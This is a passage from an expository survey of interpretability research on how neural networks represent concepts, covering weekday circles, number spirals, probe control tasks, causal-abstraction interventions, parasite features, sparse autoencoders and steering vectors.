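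They also defined when such a shape counts as a single feature. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each would split in the second. A circle splits in neither way, because knowing that a point is at the far right fixes its height, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

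Engels and colleagues call their circles non-linear only because they are not one-dimensional. The circles are evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis but good evidence for a homomorphism, because they preserve the order of the week, which a single direction could not do. Someone who tests only whether a concept has its own direction could record the weekdays as a failure, even though the relations among their activations match the relations among the days unusually well.

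### The gaps between the days

Newer tests support the circle, at least as an arrangement of seven points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each weekday in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The shortest round trip through the seven averages always followed the order of the week, which would happen by chance one time in 360.

In one test with Llama, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart around the circle. If all seven points were equally far from the centre, neighbours would always be closer than days two steps apart, which would always be closer than days three steps apart. But some neighbours would be closer together than others, whereas all neighbouring days are equally close in the week. This ring would therefore be a homomorphism for closeness in the week but, like layout A, would narrowly miss being an isomorphism.

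It is less clear what the points between the days represent. A point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might represent late Monday, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing. Engels and colleagues favoured the first possibility because phrases such as "early morning" moved the activations slightly towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts.

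They then intervened on the activations for prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the circle.

Sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Their activations stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less definite. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted all seven days together and hardly ever rotated the circle.

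Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network represents the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that weekdays are themselves discrete, so the result may not hold for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. The map from days to activations preserves the cyclic order of the days, but the evidence does not support extending it to the hours in between.

Researchers also disagree about whether models calculate with the circle. A model could answer "What day is two days after Monday?" by moving Monday's point two steps around the circle. Engels and colleagues report interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as evidence that these models use their circles for such problems. However, Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation. According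 to the title of Feucht and colleagues' paper, Llama adds in base 10 instead.

### Spirals, lengths and curves

Numbers are related in several ways. Seventeen is larger than seven, and both end in the same digit, which matters in addition. Lee and colleagues report that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used two-digit addition problems and found spiral codes for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B. Another group found a spiral for the periodic table, where elements form a sequence and repeating groups.

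An invented spiral shows what such a code can preserve. Let each number n have the position

(n/10, cos 36n°, sin 36n°),

so that the code rises by 0.1 and turns by 36 degrees with each number. After ten steps it has completed a full turn. The first coordinate preserves the order of size, and the other two depend only on the last digit. In this code, 7 is 1 away from 17 but 2.06 away from 12. Someone who compared only the distances would conclude that the code gets size wrong, even though a single direction reads size perfectly.

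Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, provide a different kind of counterexample. Lee and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that these networks can encode an item's position in the magnitude of a vector. For instance, the vector's direction might depend on the item and its length on the position. Suppose the vectors for four items point up, down, left and right, with length 2 in first position and length 1 in second. The four points for second position then lie inside the square formed by the points for first position, so no line can separate the two positions. But the length of each vector still identifies the position exactly.

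This is a more serious problem for linear methods than the weekday circle, which lies in its own plane that a researcher can find and examine. Here, position has no direction or plane separate from the items, and removing any direction would damage the items too. The code still preserves the order of positions, because earlier positions have longer vectors.

| Code | Can one direction read it? | Relation preserved |
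|---|---|---|
| Line | yes | order |
| Circle | no | order in a cycle |
| Spiral | size yes, last digit no | size and last digit, in different coordinates |
| Length | no | order |

When a code is curved, whether its distances match those among concepts can also depend on how distance is measured. On the weekday circle, the distances between days that are one, two and three days apart are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 along the circle, while the straight-line distances are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. Both measures give the same order, but only the distance along the circle is proportional to the number of days. Modell and colleagues (2025) developed a formal theory of how such curves relate to the structure of what they represent.

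A linear probe can predict dates accurately whether their activations lie on a line or a curve, so its success doesn't show which shape they form. If the activations for a year t were (t, t²), the first unit would give the year exactly, although the points form a parabola. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fits curves to Llama 2-7b's activations for the dates and places that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. For dates, the method looks for several functions of the year that linear probes can each predict, and these functions together trace a curve.

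### Structure from the text or the method

Models learn these relations from text, so a relation that texts seldom express may not appear in their activations. Merullo and colleagues (2025), cited by Lee and colleagues, found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for those whose terms rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive. The two relations have much the same logical form, each normally pairing one thing with one other, so the difference seems to come from the training text rather than the concepts. A model may also not know who runs a small company, in which case there would be no relation to find.

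Training text can produce a perfectly accurate match between relations among activations and relations among concepts. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in training data can arrange features in a circle, and people write about weekdays in patterns that follow the calendar. But a match that comes from text statistics is no reason to expect one for a rarer concept.

Other structure may come from the method. Park and colleagues extended their account of linear representations to hierarchies, and found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". This is what one would expect if "mammal" meant "animal" plus something independent. A random vector r in place of "animal" gives a very different result, which seems to confirm that the hierarchy is real. Lee and colleagues object that this contrast is almost guaranteed. With m for "mammal",

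(m − r) · r = m · r − r · r.

In a space with many dimensions, m · r is close to 0, so the result is close to −r · r, which is never 0. The comparison shows that "mammal" and "animal" are related in some way, but it doesn't test whether the relation is hierarchical.

Averaging can produce the right angle too. Suppose that cat, dog, robin and trout have perpendicular vectors of length 1, with no likeness among them, and that the vector for a category is the average over its members. Then

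mammal = (½, ½, 0, 0) and animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

The step from animal to mammal is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to "animal". But the step from animal to the meaningless category of cat and trout is also perpendicular to "animal", as is the step to any other selection from the four. A researcher who finds this right angle should check whether randomly chosen categories also produce it. Golechha and colleagues' finding that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular is another reason for this check.

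### Networks that agree on categories but not on their relations

Two networks can sort the same things equally well but differ in which categories they represent as alike. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) tested for this with a version of similarity analysis that compares the distances between activations in one network with those in another. Their small networks learned to sort colours from measurements of reflected light. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend 2023) reports that these distances correlated above 0.9 between networks with the same input format, even when their weights were very different. The correlations with distances among the inputs were only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks had not simply copied the inputs.

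Townsend repeated these experiments with similar results, then tried photographs of faces. He trained networks to identify ten people from the CAFE collection or fifteen from the Yale collection. He compared the networks using their activations for all the photographs and using their average activations for each person. The second comparison tests whether people with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another.

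| Units in the hidden layer | Collection | Correlation, all photographs | Correlation, averages per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 | CAFE | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | Yale | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 80 | CAFE | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | Yale | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The smaller networks agreed closely by the first measure and hardly at all by the second, although all the networks recognised at least 91% of new photographs. The first measure is high because every network puts photographs of the same person close together. Of the 3,160 pairs of photographs in the CAFE collection, 280 show the same person. Suppose that those 280 pairs are 1 apart on average and the others 2 apart, with random variation that has a standard deviation of about 0.13 and is unrelated between two networks. The correlation would then be 0.83, as Townsend found, even though the networks would agree only on which photographs show the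 same person.

In the smaller networks, then, "is the same person as" corresponds to a relation among activations, but "looks like" does not consistently correspond to one. A claim that such a network has located a particular person would be correct, but it would not imply anything about whom that person looks like.

Townsend got a different result when he applied the same comparison to colours. He spaced the hues equally around a colour wheel and compared their distances with those between the average activations for each hue. The correlation was 0.89 for five hues and 0.97 for ten, although the networks were not given the order of the hues. Networks that sorted the same measurements by hue, lightness or saturation developed different geometries, with correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57 between tasks. The relations a network preserves therefore depend on its task as well as its input.

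The results for colours probably differ from those for faces because colours shade into one another. A sample on the border between red and yellow has to lie between the two groups, which draws them together, while no photograph shows someone halfway between two people. The 80-unit face networks did consistently represent certain people as similar, but Townsend had no human ratings to compare them with and thought it unclear whether humans would see the same similarities.

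## Does a successful map show how the network represents a concept?

A map from activations to concepts can succeed because the network already separates the concepts in the way the map describes, or because the map is flexible enough to separate them itself. Researchers first encountered this problem with probes, and again when they started using trained maps for interventions.

### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

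*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn without help from the network. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

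| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the largest can learn almost any labels. Most English words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, so a probe could also do well on the real task by memorising words. The largest probe's 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents grammar and not just which word is present.

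Considering selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make individual words easier to recognise.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probes were substantially less accurate on random labels when applied to an untrained model instead of a trained one. A probe can memorise a word's label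 only if it can identify the word from the activations, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the layer.

Newer studies design the control around a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a model's activations. They could score well just by recognising a position in the text and learning how often that position leads to success. The study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) stayed at about 50%, while the real ones reached almost 100%. A gap that wide makes it very unlikely that the probe worked out the answer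 itself.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions were meant to go further than probes by testing whether the network uses what the map reads. But swapping a variable that is spread over many units also takes a map, from activations to new coordinates and back. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task rests on five assumptions:

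1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has at least one unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that come in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer.
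5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose we number each input to the network that adds three digits by its digits, so that (4, 5, 6) is input 456. Each input has its own activations, so the map can give those for input 456 the new coordinates (456, 456). Either coordinate then identifies the input. A researcher who claims that the first coordinate holds S = a + b can "read" S from it by translating 456 into 4 + 5 = 9.

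Swapping the first coordinate from input 456 into input 123 gives (456, 123). No input produces this pair, so the map can convert it back into any activations not already assigned to another pair. The algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. By the third assumption, some activations make the later layers output 12, and the map converts the pair into those. It can do the same for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs, which makes interchange-intervention accuracy 100%.

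The same trick works for a rival algorithm. If the first coordinate is supposed to hold only a, the predicted output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the map converts (456, 123) into activations that produce 9 instead. The network is the same in both cases, so the algorithm comes from the map the researcher built.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find one by training rotations and non-linear maps of varying complexity.

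In the hierarchical equality task, a small network receives two pairs of number lists and has to output whether the lists match in both pairs or in neither. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that checks each pair before combining the two results. With rotations, the algorithm's accuracy under interventions dropped in the third layer, as if the network no longer stored the two results separately there. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared, so a researcher's conclusion about which layers hold the two results would depend on the kind of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

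In the other task, indirect object identification, a language model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names occur. Sutter and colleagues used models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size, even though such models can't do the task.

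These untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. If a researcher replaces an input's activations with identical ones, the output stays the same, so a model that gets this input wrong must fail the test. But the test consists mostly of swaps between different inputs, and a trained map can produce the right answers for those swaps as long as different inputs have different activations.

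Training allowed simpler maps to work. The largest Pythia model in the study began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. A rotation came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Researchers can therefore learn little about these models from a perfect score alone, but the simplest map that achieves one is some evidence of what the models have learned.

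### What a restriction on the map assumes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If only rotations are allowed, a network can fail the test, so passing it is informative. But a network may fail only because it stores the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. For example, a recurrent network can encode an item's position in the length of a vector. A more flexible map could find that code, but it might also appear to find one in a network with random weights. They see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and recommend linear maps to researchers who have some reason to believe the features they are looking for are linear.

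Restricting the map to rotations assumes that each variable occupies the same directions whatever values the other variables have. The causal view of localisation therefore still needs some assumption about how activations are organised, even though it doesn't need distances between activations to match conceptual similarity.

Rotations worked best on Pythia when the model had learned the task, which could be taken as support for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they can't justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so even a rotation may learn part of the task during its own training.

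### Can simplicity and generalisation supply the limit?

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about computers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to early accounts on which a physical system performs a computation if some mapping turns its states into the computation's states, step by step. Critics responded with "triviality arguments" that a sufficiently contrived mapping would let almost anything count as a computer. David Chalmers answered by requiring the system's parts to stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea with causal abstraction, and they think the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

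Testing whether a map generalises rules out some contrived maps. The lookup table for the adding network contains an entry for each pair of inputs, so it would be no help with a pair it lacked. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map for indirect object identification scored poorly. A map that described how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones. But their maps generalised to the new examples in the main experiments, so a test set of the same kind as the training set isn't demanding enough.

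Requiring the map to be simple also rules out the lookup table, because no rotation could imitate it. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that simple maps can also mislead. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects, then add a unit that registers whether the subject is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior.

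Suppose the new unit gives −1 for "The man next to the counter" and 1 for "The woman next to the counter". Suppose also that the model already has a direction that determines the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". If both sentences have a value of −0.5 along that direction, their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). A researcher then rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate depends on the sum of the two numbers and the other on their difference. The sum is −1.5 for the sentence about the man and 0.5 for the sentence about the woman.

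| Activations | New unit | Verb direction | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | are |
| Woman, with the man's sum | 0 | −1.5 | is |

The model never uses the unit for gender, and neither sentence has a plural subject, yet the two swaps give exactly the results one would expect if the model used plural verbs for women. The rotation has combined a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with one that only affects the output. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors call such a combination a parasite feature. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found parasite features for subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition in real models.

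Requiring the map to be simple or to generalise would not exclude the rotation in this example, because the rotation is simple and would work for any sentence about a man or a woman. Checking the model's ordinary output would exclude it, because the model still continues the sentence about the woman with "is". But if the unused unit held a second copy of the subject's grammatical number, the rule would be correct and the ordinary output would agree with it. Only the location would be wrong, because half of the direction the researcher found would play no part in the model's normal computation.

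Wu and colleagues, responding to earlier examples of this kind, argued that an intervention can be sound even if it relies on directions the network doesn't normally use. That seems right if the aim is to control the output, but it is a less convincing defence of the claim that the model itself represents the concept in those directions.

### Several explanations of one network

Two researchers can also reach different explanations even if neither uses a contrived map. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions, and that one algorithm can match different parts of that network.

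An example from Geiger and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. A circuit performs the hierarchical equality task on four binary digits. In one description, it first computes B₁, which is 1 if the first two digits are equal, and B₂, which is 1 if the last two are equal. The output is 1 if B₁ = B₂. A second description keeps B₁ but replaces B₂ with D, which the circuit computes from all four digits and then copies to the output.

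Each description can be translated into the other without loss, because D is 1 when B₁ = B₂, and B₂ is 1 when B₁ = D. They differ in what counts as changing one variable alone. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed reverses the output, but changing B₁ while keeping D fixed leaves it unchanged. The two descriptions make the same predictions once we translate every intervention on one into the matching intervention on the other. To prefer one, a researcher has to decide which interventions are basic, for example by finding out which variables later layers use separately.

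*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't by itself settle where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables also requires each one to have its own group of units. This is the separate-carrier claim, and a match between the network and the algorithm as wholes doesn't establish it.

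Evidence about a network leaves a set of explanations that agree on the results of every test researchers have tried so far. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. For instance, if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, researchers cannot tell from those data which of the two a direction represents. They need to find or create texts in which one changes without the other.

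Sparse autoencoders show this problem in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. The language model is the same each time, so the differences come from the method. A model may have far more features than one autoencoder can list, and each training run may pick up a different selection, so these differences don't make any particular feature spurious. But they do count against treating the features from a single run as a complete inventory of the model's concepts. A good verbal description of a feature offers little reassurance, because Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic descriptions of features scored well even on random structure.

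Even if many explanations fit, researchers may be able to tell whether two models share one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to state the explanation. It creates variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then measures how often a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, ignoring linear changes of coordinates. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as expected when the explanations are equivalent.

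Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they built by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the numbers first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting designs but 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. For indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

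In these results, relations among activations helped to show which models worked in the same way, so activation geometry provided evidence that a purely causal test leaves out. But the method requires someone to first find the circuit, the parts of a model that matter for a task. A high score also doesn't show what the shared explanation is or where its variables are.

### Structure that the network doesn't use

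Sparse autoencoders are usually trained without regard to what later layers do with the activations. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such methods are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Activations inherit patterns from the data, and a model with limited capacity can't use all of those patterns. For example, if a network's inputs all lay on a complicated curve, its activations would lie on a curve too, even if the network treated the inputs as unrelated numbers.

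Computation can also leave structure in the activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Apollo Research describes a layer of ten units that together approximate x². Only one direction in the layer's ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, and it won't stand out to someone who looks only at the activations.

A simpler version of the problem has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The next layer adds them to get |x|, so it uses only the direction (1, 1). But if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance of the activations is four times as large along (1, −1), the direction that recovers x. A method that looks for the direction of greatest variance will therefore pick (1, −1). A linear probe can also classify perfectly whether x is positive, even though the next layer's output is the same for x and −x.

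In this case, the network's computation shows which direction matters. The output increases equally with both units, so its gradient is (1, 1). Apollo Research recommends giving methods more information of this kind, from other layers, gradients or the weights. One reader replied that these examples show how a researcher might misread activations, not that activations are the wrong place to begin. A layer's activations do contain everything the model needs for its prediction, but they may also contain much more, as they do in the two-unit layer, and a researcher can't remove the excess without considering what the network computes from them next.

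### Location, editing and steering

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that where a fact was localised in a network did not predict where editing worked best, although one might expect researchers who know where a network stores a fact to know where to change it.

The layer where a model retrieves a fact may differ from the layer where an edit can change its answer. Suppose that a model retrieves "Paris" in layer 5 and that layers 6 to 20 pass it on to the output. An edit that makes layer 12 replace "Paris" with "Rome" would change the model's answer, even though layer 12 had no part in retrieving "Paris". An edit to layer 5 might fail if the model could also retrieve "Paris" elsewhere. The localisation method may therefore have identified the right layer, despite the finding by Hase and colleagues. That finding does undermine using successful edits as evidence of where a fact is located, and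 using a fact's location to decide where to edit.

Steering gives a more direct test, because the researcher adds the direction that is supposed to represent the concept. Steering vectors work on average for many behaviours, but on a particular prompt they may have little effect or the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigates why, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector is the average change in activations from answers without the behaviour to answers with it.

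Steering was more reliable when the individual steps pointed in similar directions. Suppose two training pairs have the steps (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (1, 1). The average points in a similar direction to the first step (cosine 0.89) but is at right angles to the second. Adding the average should help with prompts like the first and do little for prompts like the second. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

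Both findings fit the idea that steering depends on a consistent offset, and they let researchers check for one before relying on it. The thesis concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates the model's possibly non-linear representation of the behaviour. However, offsets could also be inconsistent because a set of questions labelled with one personality trait involves several concepts, each well approximated by its own direction.

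The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. For the same behaviour, the different prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Success in steering a behaviour therefore doesn't identify one vector as the model's representation of that behaviour.
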